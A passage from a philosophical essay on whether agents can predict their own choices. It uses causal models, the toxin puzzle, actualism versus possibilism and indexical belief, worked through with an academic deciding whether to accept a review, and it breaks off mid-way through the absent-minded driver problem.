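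Liu and Price draw on the philosopher Richard Moran's work on self-knowledge to give a deeper reason for the gap than slow thinking. Someone who wants to know whether she believes that it is raining normally looks out of the window rather than examining her own mind. The question about her belief is "transparent" to a question about the weather. Moran says the same of action. The academic answers "Will I accept?" by considering whether to accept, and a forecast based on his record doesn't answer the question he is asking. A phone could calculate a probability of 0.54 for him, but he alone would still be responsible for the decision.

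Liu and Price concede that much of the dispute is about words. If a number that the academic worked out on Sunday and still remembers counts as a credence, then he has one on Monday, and the strong thesis is false. They also think that much of the disagreement between Levi and the decision theorist James Joyce, who argued in 2002 that agents can predict their own acts, is verbal. Joyce treats a partly formed intention as a kind of belief, which comes in degrees and which the agent revises as he deliberates. But he also holds that it is always a fallacy to reason "I am likely to do this, so I should". In *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (2019), Liu and Price report his principle that a deliberating agent may legitimately ignore any evidence about what she is likely to do, which they think is very close to what Levi wanted.

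Vavova had already objected, in *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016), that Hájek attacks the wrong target. The more plausible thesis is about whether an agent may take into account evidence of what he is likely to do, and it can be true even if he has a probability for every option. This seems the better way to put the question. The academic does no harm by remembering the figure 0.54, but the question is whether it should affect his answer. It could legitimately do so if it were evidence about his character.

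### A ban that moves with the week

Defenders of the thesis mostly apply it only to the choice an agent is making now. Ramsey noted that a person can treat his own future act as an "intellectual problem", by asking whether he will be able to keep something up, but only by "dissociating" his future self. Rabinowicz quotes Levi making a similar point, that an agent facing a sequence of choices may well have probabilities for what he will choose at the second stage, because at the first stage he does not regard those later options as open to him.

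Liu and Price imagine a guest at a bed and breakfast. The owner asks whether he will have toast this morning and whether he expects to have it tomorrow. His answer to the first question is a decision, and if he says yes, she can charge him for the toast even if he leaves it. His answer to the second is only a forecast. When his forecasts keep turning out wrong, she loses patience and asks both questions about today. While he is still deciding, he can only hear the second question as a repeat of the first.

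On Monday, then, the academic's writing has a probability but his answer does not. By Friday his answer is known, and his writing no longer has a probability. The model is the same on both days, so the strong thesis brings back a distinguished moment, which the agent has to supply, like the index t in the theories of Everitt and colleagues.

Even on Monday, his forecast for Friday can imply a probability that he accepts. The model's overall probability that he writes is 0.36, and its probability that he writes given that he accepts is 2/3. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.54 again, the probability that he accepts. If he may not assign that probability, he can have at most a conditional forecast of what he will do on Friday if he accepts, which is all that do(A=1) requires. The acts are more tightly linked in a case from Hájek, who is choosing between pizza and Chinese food tonight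 and believes that he will choose the same way next Tuesday. If he can have no probability for tonight's choice, he can have none for next Tuesday's.

One could replace the moving ban with a ban on probabilities for all of one's future acts, and Rabinowicz reports that Spohn seems to have considered this. But the academic would then have no probability that he writes if he accepts, so he could not evaluate accepting unless he chose Friday's act along with Monday's. Levi thinks the moving ban itself implies that choosing a whole plan at the start is not equivalent to making its choices one by one. If "accept and write" is a single option on Monday, writing is part of what the academic is choosing and has no probability. If he leaves Friday's choice until Friday, he can forecast it on Monday. Whether he should rely on that forecast is a separate question, and *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning*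 (2020) argues that the usual objections to self-prediction do not justify a blanket ban on it.

The ban also depends on who the agent is. Hájek imagines someone who knows a great deal about two people's decisions and knows that she is one of the two, but not which one. Under the thesis, she can't assign a probability to her own choice, but she can't tell which choice is hers. Similarly, an academic who had lost track of the days couldn't tell whether the ban applied to Monday's answer or Friday's writing.

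### Decisions that make themselves true

Ismael (2007), in *Freedom, Compulsion, and Causation*, explains why beliefs about one's own present decision are odd. Someone describing a building can look at it to find out what is true, but someone who says "I promise to come" cannot first check whether she is promising, because saying the words makes it so. Ismael thinks decisions work like promises. The academic makes "I am deciding to accept" true by deciding to accept, and "I am deciding to decline" true by deciding to decline, so wanting to say something true gives him no reason to prefer one to the other. He has to look elsewhere for guidance, so "Will I accept?" becomes "Should I accept?", which leads him to ask what would happen if he did.

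Ismael thinks causal knowledge becomes indispensable here. An outside observer who only wants to know what happens needs only correlations. An agent has to know which correlations would still hold if he acted differently, and in his own picture of the world his acts count as interventions. Ismael stresses that they count as interventions only for the agent himself, and only while he is deliberating. Questions about his decisions at other times, such as "Did I decide on the blue sofa yesterday?" and "Will I decide not to go through with it when the time comes?", are ordinary questions that one can answer correctly or incorrectly.

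When someone decides to do something, it is certain that they have decided, but not that they will do it. Ismael contrasts deciding to raise an arm, which nearly always works, with deciding to make a delicious risotto, which works less often for her. Similarly, if the academic decides on Monday to write on Friday, it is still uncertain whether he will write.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe pointed to the same difference in the 1950s. "I am going to be sick" is usually a prediction, which you support with evidence, while "I am going to take a walk" usually expresses an intention, which you support with reasons. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) separates the two with a thought experiment. Neuroscientists have put a chip in your brain that controls your thoughts, and they tell you they will send you out for a walk at lunchtime. You believe them, so you predict that you will go for a walk,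 but you have not decided to.

Ismael's account explains why the academic cannot use evidence about what he will decide to settle what to decide. It gives weaker support to the claim that he has no such evidence. Either answer would make itself true, but he may still have good grounds for thinking one more likely. Fernandes (2016), in *A Deliberative Account of Causation*, sets a weaker condition on deliberation, that an agent's beliefs must not already settle how he will decide, and that his decision must settle what he will do. A probability of 0.54 meets the first half of this condition, but certainty would not. Fernandes also argues that Ismael, Joyce and the philosopher David Velleman, who all explain an agent's freedom by his licence to form beliefs unconstrained by evidence, end up relying on an unexplained ability to believe at will.

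### Credence that shifts during deliberation

Probabilities for acts are central to some decision theories. In 1983, Richard Jeffrey added a test called ratifiability to his evidential theory. The agent supposes that he has finally decided on an option, updates his beliefs on that supposition, and asks whether carrying out the option still looks at least as good as switching to another. The test needs a gap, however small, between deciding and acting, so that he can decide on one option and consider carrying out another. In Newcomb's problem, someone who has decided to take one box will be almost sure that it holds the large prize, and will then see that taking both boxes would get him a little more. Taking one box is therefore not ratifiable, so Jeffrey could reach the causal theorist's verdict without using causal notions.

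Ratifiability doesn't settle the review case. If character influences the academic's decision the same way it influences his answer, both options are ratifiable. Similarly, whichever answer he gives, he will think on Tuesday that he chose correctly.

Brian Skyrms turned the same idea into a process. As Hájek describes it, the agent starts undecided, with some probability for each option, and uses his present beliefs to calculate what each is worth. He then raises his probability for any option worth more than the average, weighted by his current probabilities, and calculates again. The agent has decided when one option has a probability of virtually 1.

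If a growing inclination to accept is evidence of the academic's diligence in the same way as accepting itself, his probability of being diligent is p × 2/3 + (1 − p) × 0.087, where p is his current probability of accepting.

| Probability of accepting | Probability that he is diligent | Value of accepting | Value of declining | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.26 | 2.6 | 5 | Accepting becomes less likely |
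| 0.54 | 0.40 | 4.0 | 5 | Accepting becomes less likely |
| 0.71 | 0.50 | 5.0 | 5 | No change |
| 0.80 | 0.55 | 5.5 | 5 | Accepting becomes more likely |
| 0.95 | 0.64 | 6.4 | 5 | Accepting becomes more likely |

Deliberation leads him to decline if his initial probability of accepting is 0.54, but to accept if it is 0.80. The formula for do(A=1) doesn't include this probability, but the result still depends on it through P(s), because his inclination to accept now affects what he believes about his character.

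Accepting because one was already likely to accept looks like the reasoning that Joyce calls a fallacy. A follower of Skyrms can reply that the 0.80 matters only as a sign of diligence, which is a good reason to accept. But this reply works only if the agent's inclination to accept is a sign of diligence. If p changes only through calculation, he learns no more about his character from the changes than he would from an acceptance based purely on calculation. His probability of being diligent then stays at 0.4, and he declines whatever the initial value of p.

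Deliberation can also fail to settle. In Death in Damascus, a story Rabinowicz discusses, a man must be in one of two cities tomorrow, and Death, who is very good at predicting him, will be waiting in the city he expects the man to choose. As the man inclines towards one city, he becomes more confident that Death will be there, and the other looks safer, so neither choice is ratifiable. Frank Arntzenius, who built on Skyrms's work, allows deliberation to end in an equilibrium where neither option has a probability close to 1. In the simplest symmetrical version, the man ends up giving each city a probability of one half. Someone who says that agents cannot have probabilities for their own options needs another explanation of why this man keeps changing his mind.

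### Intention as evidence

*Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (2015), by the computer scientists Elias Bareinboim, Andrew Forney and Judea Pearl, shows how an agent can learn from its inclinations and still intervene on its act. The paper describes a casino with two slot machines. The casino has discovered that gamblers' choices depend on whether they are drunk and whether the machines are blinking, and it sets the payouts accordingly. Half the gamblers are drunk, the machines blink half the time, and the two are independent. The gamblers don't know that either makes a difference.

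| Gambler | Machines | Machine he is about to play | Chance that it pays | Chance that the other pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | Not blinking | 1 | 10% | 50% |
| Sober | Blinking | 2 | 10% | 50% |
| Drunk | Not blinking | 2 | 20% | 40% |
| Drunk | Blinking | 1 | 20% | 40% |

In the story, gamblers who choose their own machine win 15% of the time on either one. When an inspector assigns people to machines at random, each machine pays out 30% of the time, the legal minimum. Neither figure gives a gambler a reason to prefer either machine. But a gambler who notices which machine he is about to play, and then plays the other, wins 45% of the time.

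In symbols, the gambler chooses the machine a that maximises E(Yₐ | X = x), where x is the machine he intends to play and Yₐ is what he would win on machine a. This has the form of the counterfactual the academic considered on Saturday, "given that I did this, what would have happened if I had done that?" Normally people can ask this only after they have acted. The gambler can ask it beforehand because he stops between the intention and the act, using the intention as evidence and the act as the variable he sets.

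The academic can do the same if he adds a variable for his first inclination on Monday, and if that inclination is to accept with probability 0.9 when he is diligent and 0.3 when he is not. If he is inclined to accept, he is diligent with probability 2/3. His inclination is now in the past, so he can condition on it and then intervene on his answer, and accepting is worth 6.67. If he is inclined to decline, accepting is worth 0.87. Unlike the gambler, he should follow his inclination in either case. Doing so is worth 0.54 × 6.67 + 0.46 × 5 = 5.9 on average, while ignoring his inclination and declining is worth 5.

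Causal and evidential theorists can both follow this advice, since the academic never treats his answer as evidence about his character. The advice works only if the inclination he notices is one that his character produced, and not one that he has reasoned himself into. The model represents the inclination and the answer as two dated variables, perhaps five minutes apart, but he can use the inclination to choose the answer only if he also realises that he has felt it and has not yet replied to the editor.

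## Later choices: predicted or decided

When the academic answers the editor on Monday, he also has to either predict or decide whether he will write on Friday. If he sets only his answer (A) and predicts the writing (W), accepting is worth 4 and declining is worth 5, so he should decline. If he treats writing as part of the same choice and sets both, accepting and writing is worth 10, so he should accept.

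Both calculations use the same model, and the model doesn't determine which one he should rely on. That depends on what his options are on Monday. Moral philosophers have argued about this since the 1970s, usually with Professor Procrastinate as their example.

### What the professor would do and what she could do

If Professor Procrastinate agreed to comment on the student's paper, she would not do it. Agreeing therefore leads to the worst result if she treats her later act as something to predict, but to the best result if she can choose that act now.

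According to actualism, what an agent ought to do depends on what would actually happen if she did it, including what she herself would do later. The professor should therefore decline. According to possibilism, she ought to do whatever is part of the best course of action she could follow over the rest of her life. She should therefore agree, because the best course is to agree and then comment. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, both sides can accept that she is able to agree and that, having agreed, she would be able to comment. They disagree about whether this makes "agree and comment" an option that matters to what she should do today.

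The main objection to possibilism is that someone who acts on it may bring about the worst outcome. Possibilism implies that the professor ought to agree, however badly the student would suffer if nobody commented. Possibilists reply that she has an unconditional obligation to agree and comment, and a conditional obligation to decline given that she won't comment. They can also explain why a friend should advise her to decline. Fred Feldman compares such advice to dealing with a child who always does the opposite of what he is told. If lives depend on his turning right, we should tell him to turn left, even though he ought to turn right. This explanation works less well when the professor is advising herself, since she can hardly trick herself into doing what she ought to do by believing she ought to do something else.

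Christopher Woodard's case is closer to the academic's because only the agent's own interests are at stake. Smith would do best to buy a plane ticket and board the plane, but she is afraid of flying, and if she bought the ticket she would stay at home. Woodard finds it hard to believe that this fact about what she would do is irrelevant to whether she should buy the ticket. The possibilist Michael Zimmerman answers that boarding is under her control, and that control is what matters in both moral and prudential cases.

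Actualism can require wrongdoing that the agent could easily avoid. Suppose a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow if he kills nobody today, but nobody tomorrow if he kills one person today. He is able to refrain from killing on both days. Actualism nevertheless implies that he ought to kill someone today. The forecast behind this is correct, but it lets him treat tomorrow's murders as if somebody else were going to commit them.

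Jackson and Pargetter, who defended actualism, accept both answers. In a passage quoted in *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), they say we should evaluate each option by what the agent would do if she took it, but which set of options we should look at depends on the question. If the question is whether to say yes or no, the professor ought to say no. If it is what to do over the whole period, she ought to say yes and write. She can't do both, but *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes their explanation of why she can still do everything she ought. She ought to say no only because she wouldn't write if she said yes. If she did say yes and write, that reason would no longer hold, and she would have no obligation to say no.

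On their view, both of the professor's calculations are correct, one for each set of intervention targets. They must also reject the principle that someone who ought to do two things together ought to do each of them, since on their view the professor ought to agree and write but ought not to agree. Critics add that the view leaves open which obligation should guide her, though she can send the editor only one reply.

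### What an agent can secure

Holly Smith, who devised the professor's case, changed her mind about which kind of ability matters. At first she held that an agent can do a later act if a series of acts leads to it and he will be able to perform each one when its time comes. She later thought that an agent couldn't make practical use of advice to do the later act if he would fail to do it whatever he now intended, so she required that he would do it if he now wanted to.

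Douglas Portmore's intermediate view, securitism, develops this idea. *What Are Our Options?* argues that an agent's options at a time are the acts that are then "scrupulously securable" by her. Roughly, an act is securable in this sense if she can now have an intention and permissible attitudes that would together lead her to perform it. The restriction to permissible attitudes excludes some ways of controlling oneself. Suppose that at 2 p.m. a man can ensure that he will eat a healthy dinner at 6 only by convincing himself that his life depends on it. He is not obligated to hold this irrational belief, so at 2 p.m. he is not obligated to eat the healthy dinner.

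Portmore's verdict on the professor depends on why she would fail to comment. If she would fail whatever she intended today, commenting isn't securable, and she should decline. But if she would fail only because she would agree while intending to break her promise, and if deciding now to agree and comment would lead her to do both, she should agree. An actualist who considered only what would follow from agreeing would tell her to decline in both cases.

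Securitism inherits some of actualism's problems. Critics, including Vessel in *Against Securitism, the New Breed of Actualism in Consequentialist Thought* (2015), object that an agent can still escape an obligation by having a character so bad that her present intentions could not bring about the better act.

Jacob Ross challenges Portmore's view with the case of Sally, who has an excellent character today that kidnappers are going to corrupt. The best intention she can form today would lead her to kill exactly one person in five years, and no intention she can form today would lead her to kill no one. When the day comes, she will still be able to avoid killing anyone. On Portmore's view, she ought as of today to kill one person in five years, but on the day itself she ought to kill no one, so the verdict on the same act depends on when one assesses it. Ross proposes instead that an agent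 ought, at every time, to be doing the best she can at that time, holding fixed only what isn't up to her then. On this proposal, Sally ought throughout not to kill anyone. Securitists can reply that nothing she does today will secure this, and that she should treat the parts of her future she can't secure as she would treat other people's acts.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers

Economists came to a similar problem by studying changing preferences. Someone who plans to save for retirement may prefer to spend the money each time a payment falls due. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) attributes this to how people discount future rewards. A person can prefer a larger, later reward when both are far off, then prefer the smaller one when it is close. Robert Strotz analysed such reversals in the 1950s. In the 1970s, Peter Hammond distinguished naive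 choosers, who ignore them, from sophisticated choosers, who predict them and plan accordingly. The philosopher Edward McClennen later defended resolute choosers, who adopt a plan and stick to it.

We can apply these labels to the academic, although his problem is his character rather than a change in what he prefers.

| Chooser | What he sets on Monday | What he expects | What he gets on average |
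|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | A and W | 10 | 4 |
| Sophisticated | A only | 5 | 5 |
| Resolute | A and W | 10 | 10 |

The sophisticated academic reasons like an actualist. The naive academic sets the same variables as a possibilist, but he mistakenly expects a review. A possibilist can know that the professor won't comment and still think she ought to agree.

The naive and the resolute academic make the same calculation on Monday and differ only in what they do on Friday. In the model, a resolute academic is simply a diligent one, and doing a resolute academic's calculation does not make anyone diligent.

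Bermúdez (2010) makes a related objection, that the perspective from which resolute choice seems compelling is not the one from which it can guide action. On Monday the academic can see that he would be better off as someone who carries out his plans. On Friday he has to decide whether to write, and if his preferences have changed, what he saw on Monday may no longer move him. *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?* reports an experiment in which most subjects were naive or resolute, with slightly more of them naive, and very few were sophisticated.

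Brian Hedden proposed in 2012 that an agent's only options are the decisions she can make now. Schwarz quotes his example of Jane, who is able to ford a creek but seriously doubts that she can, because the water is fast and up to mid-thigh. Fording the creek has the highest expected utility of the things she can do, but Hedden denies that she ought to ford it. Schwarz thinks Hedden is wrong to attribute the view this example refutes to David Lewis, who counted as options only the most detailed descriptions of an agent's present action that she can make true at will.

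On either account, writing on Friday isn't one of the academic's options on Monday. But Hedden does count deciding on Monday to write on Friday as an option, and it is also the sort of intention that Portmore's test applies to. The decision happens at a particular time and may have effects, so the model can include it.

### A variable for Monday's resolve

Let R, which earlier stood for Dawid's switch, now stand for whether the academic resolves on Monday to write the review on Friday. The following calculation doesn't come from any of the works cited, and its numbers are again illustrative.

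Suppose that diligent men who accept write their reviews whether or not they resolve to. Dilatory men never write without a resolution, but half of those who make one keep it. To put this in the model, we add an outside factor H, which is 1 if a dilatory man's resolution would hold until Friday and 0 if it wouldn't, each with probability 0.5, and which is independent of everything else outside the model. Friday's equation becomes

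W = A × max(S, R × H).

If the academic accepts and resolves, he writes with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7.

| What he sets on Monday | Probability of a review | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| He declines | 0 | 5 |
| He accepts without resolving | 0.4 | 4 |
| He accepts and resolves | 0.7 | 7 |

He should accept and resolve. In general, accepting and resolving is worth 10p, where p is the probability that he then writes, so it is better than declining when p is above 0.5. With these numbers, p is above 0.5 if resolutions hold for more than one dilatory man in six. An academic who knew he was dilatory would need his resolution to hold more than half the time.

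W still follows its equation, and he never sets it on Monday. Whether he controls his writing on Friday is now an ordinary causal question about how much setting R changes the probability of W. Smith's later test and Portmore's both treat control as all or nothing, since the agent either would perform the later act if she had the right intention or would not. Control can come in degrees when it is represented by the arrow from R to W, and a resolution can be worth making even if it often fails.

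The question is causal, so records of other people's resolutions may mislead him. Suppose that resolving has no effect, but that 80% of the diligent men who accept also resolve to write, compared with 20% of the dilatory ones. Then 28.8% of all academics are diligent men who accept and resolve, and 3.6% are dilatory men who do so. Eight out of nine of them will write their reviews, but only because most are diligent. Setting R to 1 would leave the academic's probability of writing at 0.4, so he should decline.

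The same method covers stronger kinds of commitment. *Dynamic Choice* describes people who sign up for automatic pension payments or promise a friend that they will save, and Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast. If the academic could pay for an arrangement that made him certain to write, it would be worth up to 3 more to him than resolving to write. If resolving had no effect on whether he wrote, the arrangement would be worth up to 5, the difference between a certain review and declining.

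If only one procrastinator in ten kept his resolution, accepting and resolving to write would be worth 4.6, and the academic should decline. A possibilist would disagree and say that he ought to accept, because he is able to write on Friday whether or not he resolves to on Monday. But that is a claim about what he ought to do across the whole week, and it gives him no reason to expect more than 4.6 if he accepts.

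### Intentions that pay

The calculation assumes that the academic can set R the same way he sets his answer. *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka 1983) describes a case where this assumption fails. A billionaire offers you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A perfect brain scanner will check your intention. You don't have to drink the toxin to get the money, which will be in your account hours before you are due to drink it.

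In a causal model of the offer, arrows run from intending to the money, from intending to drinking, and from drinking to illness. No arrow runs from drinking to the money. If you treat the intention as you would treat R, setting it looks like an excellent choice, because it brings you a million dollars, and by the afternoon you will have no reason to drink, so you won't be ill.

Kavka answers that you can't form the intention in this way. If at midnight you plan to leave the toxin alone, you don't intend to drink it. At most, you intend to intend to drink it. He sees an intention as a disposition to act that rests on reasons for the act itself, rather than as a command one gives oneself. The million-dollar prize gives you a reason to intend to drink the toxin, but you have no reason to drink it. *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* reports wide but not universal agreement that ordinary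 rational agents couldn't form the intention simply by deciding.

Kavka's rules forbid hiring a hypnotist to implant the intention. Hypnosis would count as an intervention because it would set the intention independently of the agent's reasons. Without it, the intention keeps its equation, which makes it depend on the agent's reasons for drinking. A modeller can write do(intend = 1) and compute the result, but the agent cannot carry out that intervention.

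The puzzle remains even if the scanner is imperfect. Wapner (2024) calculates the expected results of the offer when the scanner can misread people, and puts the accuracy of present methods at 70–80%. If the scanner judged 80% of honest people and 80% of liars correctly, someone who falsely claimed the intention would still have a one-in-five chance of the million. Actually having the intention would raise the chance to four in five, so the offer would still greatly reward an intention that one can't form merely to collect the money.

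The academic is better placed, because his reasons for resolving to write are also reasons for writing. Once he has accepted, a review is worth 10 and no review is worth 0, on Friday as much as on Monday, so he can expect to have a reason to carry out his intention. His difficulty is more likely to be lack of confidence. According to *Dynamic Choice*, people presumably can't intend to do something they are confident they won't do. A procrastinator who is convinced that his resolutions never last may therefore be unable to make one, even if he is wrong about how well they work.

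McClennen and David Gauthier think it would be rational to drink the toxin. They judge a way of deliberating by how well it serves the agent's concerns overall. Someone who sticks to plans that were worth adopting gets the million and a day's illness, which is better than getting neither. Many philosophers see this conclusion as a reason to reject their theory.

### Why a resolution might hold

Michael Bratman's work on planning explains how a resolution made on Monday could affect what happens on Friday. In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (2009), he observes that people settle on partial plans in advance and fill them in over time. Such plans would be of little use if people constantly reopened them. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, he emphasises habits of not reconsidering. An academic with such habits may sit down to write on Friday without asking himself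 again whether to.

According to Alberts's *Bratman on Intending*, Bratman rejects both the theory that one should always stick to a plan and the theory that one should always follow one's present ranking of the options. He proposes that a planner should also consider whether she would later regret abandoning the plan. The academic would regret on Saturday not having written his review, so he should keep Monday's resolution and write it. Someone who had been paid for intending to drink the toxin would be glad the next day that she hadn't drunk it, so the test doesn't support drinking it.

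Bratman's theory concerns whether it is rational to keep to a plan, which the arrow from R to W doesn't represent. The arrow would be just as strong if half of all dilatory men kept their resolutions out of superstition. This omission doesn't matter for Monday's decision, because the academic only needs to know how likely he is to write. It matters on Friday, when he has to decide whether to write, because the statistics about resolutions don't give him a reason to.

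Schwenkler (2024), in *How Temptation Works*, argues that Bratman overlooks a common way for resolutions to fail. In his example, he has decided to spend the morning writing a paper. He answers emails, fetches coffee, reads a chapter of a book and reformats his bibliography, and by noon he has added only a paragraph and a footnote. He never changed his mind about writing, but each distraction seemed compatible with his decision, which didn't specify how to spend each minute. If Schwenkler is right, the academic may fail to write on Friday without reconsidering his plan or changing his preferences. A forecast based only on Friday's preferences would not predict this failure. A resolution to have a first page by ten o'clock might hold better than a resolution to write on Friday, since it would be harder to break without noticing.

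### Choosing the targets

On Monday the academic sets A and R and forecasts W. On Friday he already knows A and R, and he sets W. The resolve variable determines how far his influence extends on Monday, but he still treats different variables as targets on different days.

The academic should compare "accept and resolve" with declining. He shouldn't try to avoid this problem by forecasting R as well and expecting less from accepting if he thinks he probably won't resolve. Smith's 1978 example of a driver in a tunnel shows why. Jones is behind a slow truck and is going to change lanes without accelerating, which is illegal and will disrupt the traffic. Given that she is going to change lanes, it would be better to accelerate. Given that she isn't going to accelerate, it would be better to stay in her lane. If she follows both pieces of advice, she stays in her lane, accelerates and hits the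 truck. Smith concluded that an agent shouldn't hold fixed anything she is freely doing at the same time, and should compare complete combinations of present acts. Jones should therefore stay in her lane and not accelerate.

This rule depends on which acts are simultaneous. Suppose he has to answer the editor at 9:00 and can't make his resolution until 9:05. At 9:00 the resolution is a later act, so he has to predict it. If he would make it with probability q, accepting is worth 7q + 4(1 − q) = 4 + 3q, and he should accept only if q is above 1/3. If he can make the resolution before he replies, he can choose to make it, and accepting is then worth 7. The model can represent either timetable, but in both he must distinguish the acts he is choosing from those that come later.

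We could list the variables that belong to each decision, with A and R for Monday's and W for Friday's. This list is as tenseless as the rest of the model, and the academic, his colleague and the editor could all accept it. The academic could use it to work out what to set at each decision, provided he knew which decision he was making.

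## Finding the current decision in the model

The academic can see from his model that his answer to the editor is due at 9:00 on Monday, but whether he reaches for his keyboard depends on whether he realises that it is now 9:00 on Monday. Many philosophers think this realisation requires a special kind of belief that no further detail in the model could supply.

### Beliefs that get people moving

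The best-known example comes from John Perry's *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979). A professor wants to be on time for a department meeting and correctly believes all morning that it starts at noon. At noon he is still sitting in his office, and then he gets up and goes. He has come to believe something he would express as "it starts now", although he hasn't learned anything new about when the meeting starts. An indexical is a word such as "I", "here" or "now", whose reference depends on who uses it, where and when. Perry argued that if we replace "now" with a date or a description, we no longer explain why the professor got up.

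Arthur Prior had made a similar point about feelings in 1959. People say "Thank goodness that's over" when an ordeal ends. They aren't thankful that its end date is, say, Friday, 15 June 1954, which they may have known for weeks without feeling any relief. Prior thought this counted against a tenseless account of reality.

David Lewis imagined two gods who know every fact that one can state without indexicals. One sits on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, while the other sits on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Yet neither knows which of the two he is. Lewis concluded that some beliefs are self-locating, meaning they are about who or when one is. He represented them with centred worlds, each a possible world with one individual and one time marked in it. *De Se Beliefs and Centred Uncertainty* defends this approach against Robert Stalnaker, who thinks ordinary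 propositions are enough.

D.H. Mellor accepted that people need tensed beliefs but denied that reality has tense. The academic's belief "my answer is due now" is true if he has it when his answer is due, and whether he does is a tenseless fact. The belief that his answer is due at 9:00 can't explain why he acts at 9:00 rather than at another time, because he can hold it at any hour. So he needs the tensed belief, even if no tensed fact corresponds to it. The same reply applies to Prior's relief, which requires a belief that the ordeal is over.

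Soteriou, in *Determining the Future*, also thinks that agents have an unavoidably tensed perspective "whether or not reality is itself tensed". Someone who decides to do something tomorrow assumes that she will do it when she makes her other plans, much as she might assume that the tide will come in. But she thinks her own action has to make this assumption true, so she can't just wait for it to happen. An academic who has decided to write on Friday therefore has to notice when Friday comes, while a colleague who has only predicted that she will write does not.

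### Is "now" special?

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever deny in *The Inessential Indexical* (2013) that indexicals have a special role in action. They think Perry's examples only show that someone can think of one thing in two ways without realising they are the same. This also happens with names, as when Lois Lane wants to talk to Superman and ignore Clark Kent. Ofra Magidor's *The Myth of the De Se* (2015) similarly treats the puzzles about first-personal belief as cases of more general puzzles about belief.

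A defender of Perry can answer that Lois needs only one more belief, that Clark Kent is Superman. But the professor could learn that noon is when the church bell rings and when the sun is highest, and still not get up until he also believed "that's now". Cappelen and Dever reply that explanations by belief have to stop somewhere, since even someone who believes "I must go now" may stay in his chair. On their account, an agent has a set of actions it can perform, and its beliefs and desires can prompt one of these without an indexical belief in between.

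They may be right about belief, since an alarm clock rings at seven without believing anything. But something in the clock has to change between 6:59 and 7:00, and it has to keep pace with the actual time. The academic's causal model can't do this, because it is the same at 8:59 as at 9:00. So he needs something besides the model to keep track of time, whether that is an indexical belief or a simpler mechanism.

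### A model plus a pointer

We can adapt Lewis's centred worlds by pairing a causal model M with a pointer d, which names one of the decisions in M. To use the pair (M, d), the agent conditions on what he has observed by decision d, sets the variables that belong to d, and forecasts the later ones. Moving the pointer from Monday's decision to Friday's changes which variables the academic sets, but does not change M.

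The pointer can't be another variable in M. A variable has only one value in each context, and the same week contains both decisions, so a variable for "today" would have to be both Monday and Friday. Dated copies of the variable would just be a clock again, and wouldn't show which reading is current. The pointer also has no equation for an intervention to replace. The academic can intervene on his watch by putting it forward, but he can't bring about Friday's decision by setting d to Friday.

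An agent who has lost track of time can spread his belief over pairs of a context u and a decision d. If C(u, d) is his probability for a pair, one natural formula for the value of an act x is

Σ C(u, d) × V(u, do(X_d = x)),

where X_d is the variable he would be setting if d were the current decision, and V is the value of the result. The formula changes one act at a time and leaves the agent's other acts to their equations.

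The pointer also needs its own rules for updating. On Monday the academic is certain that it is Monday, and by Tuesday he should be certain that it isn't. Ordinary conditioning can't make this change, because it never raises a probability from 0. In *The Epistemology and Auto-Epistemology of Temporal Self-Location and Forgetfulness*, Spohn proposes two rules for changing probabilities through our inner sense of time, and a third for rearranging beliefs after forgetting.

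Yves Lespérance and Hector Levesque developed a similar logic for robots in *Indexical Knowledge and Robot Action* (1995). They evaluate statements at a world, an agent and a time, and "self" and "now" refer to that agent and time. A robot knows something if it is true at every combination of the three that is consistent with the robot's information. They observe that a robot can usually pick up an object if it knows where the object is relative to itself. It needn't know the absolute position of either, so a theory that required this would overstate the knowledge needed.

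Such a robot has a pointer but doesn't know where the pointer is on the map. Perry's professor has the opposite problem. If the editor phones and asks for an answer, the academic can say yes without knowing that it is Monday. He needs to know the day only to relate his answer to something he knows by its date, such as the Friday deadline. Lespérance and Levesque's logic describes what an agent knows and can do, whereas the pointed model can use probabilities and values to rank the agent's options.

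### Must an agent's experience be successive?

McKenna (2021), in *Agency and the Successive Structure of Time-Consciousness*, argues that in any world with laws like ours, an agent's experiences must come one after another. McKenna calls this the Succession Requirement. An agent can meet it without noticing the order of its experiences or having beliefs containing "now".

The possible exceptions are beings who experience their whole lives at once, like the aliens in Ted Chiang's *Story of Your Life* or, as some medieval theologians thought, God. McKenna imagines one, called Abbott, opening an investment firm and gives three reasons why Abbott isn't an agent.

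- Abbott's experience on Monday would have to include Friday's prices, but the causal processes that carry information run from earlier to later.
- Abbott perceives everything the firm will ever buy, so at no stage is a purchase still undecided. This is supposed to be worse than foreknowledge. An insider may know that she will buy a share tomorrow and still choose to buy it.
- Intentions have to change as an agent finishes one thing and turns to the next. A single unchanging state couldn't cause different actions at different times.

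The first reason is strong, but it shows only that our physics rules Abbott out. The second reason depends on Abbott perceiving its own purchases. A being that experienced everything except its own purchases at once might still have those purchases left to decide.

The third reason matters most for causal models, which don't change during the week either. One might reply that a single fixed disposition can produce different acts on different days if something else supplies the date. McKenna answers that toasters have dispositions too, and that intending to do something feels like something. This will persuade only those who already think that agency requires experience. Without that premise, the argument still shows that something must change during the week, but a moving pointer would be enough.

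### The absent-minded driver

Sometimes an agent knows that he faces a decision but can't tell which one. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a man in a bar planning his drive home. His home is off the second exit from the highway, and reaching it is worth 4. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he takes neither, he spends the night at a motel, worth 1. The two intersections look the same to him, and when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed the other.

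He therefore has to use the same rule at both. Always exiting gets him 0 and never exiting gets him 1. He can do better by leaving it to chance. If he drives on with probability p at each intersection, his expected payoff is

U(p) = (1 − p) × 0 + p(1 − p) × 4 + p² × 1 = 4p − 3p².

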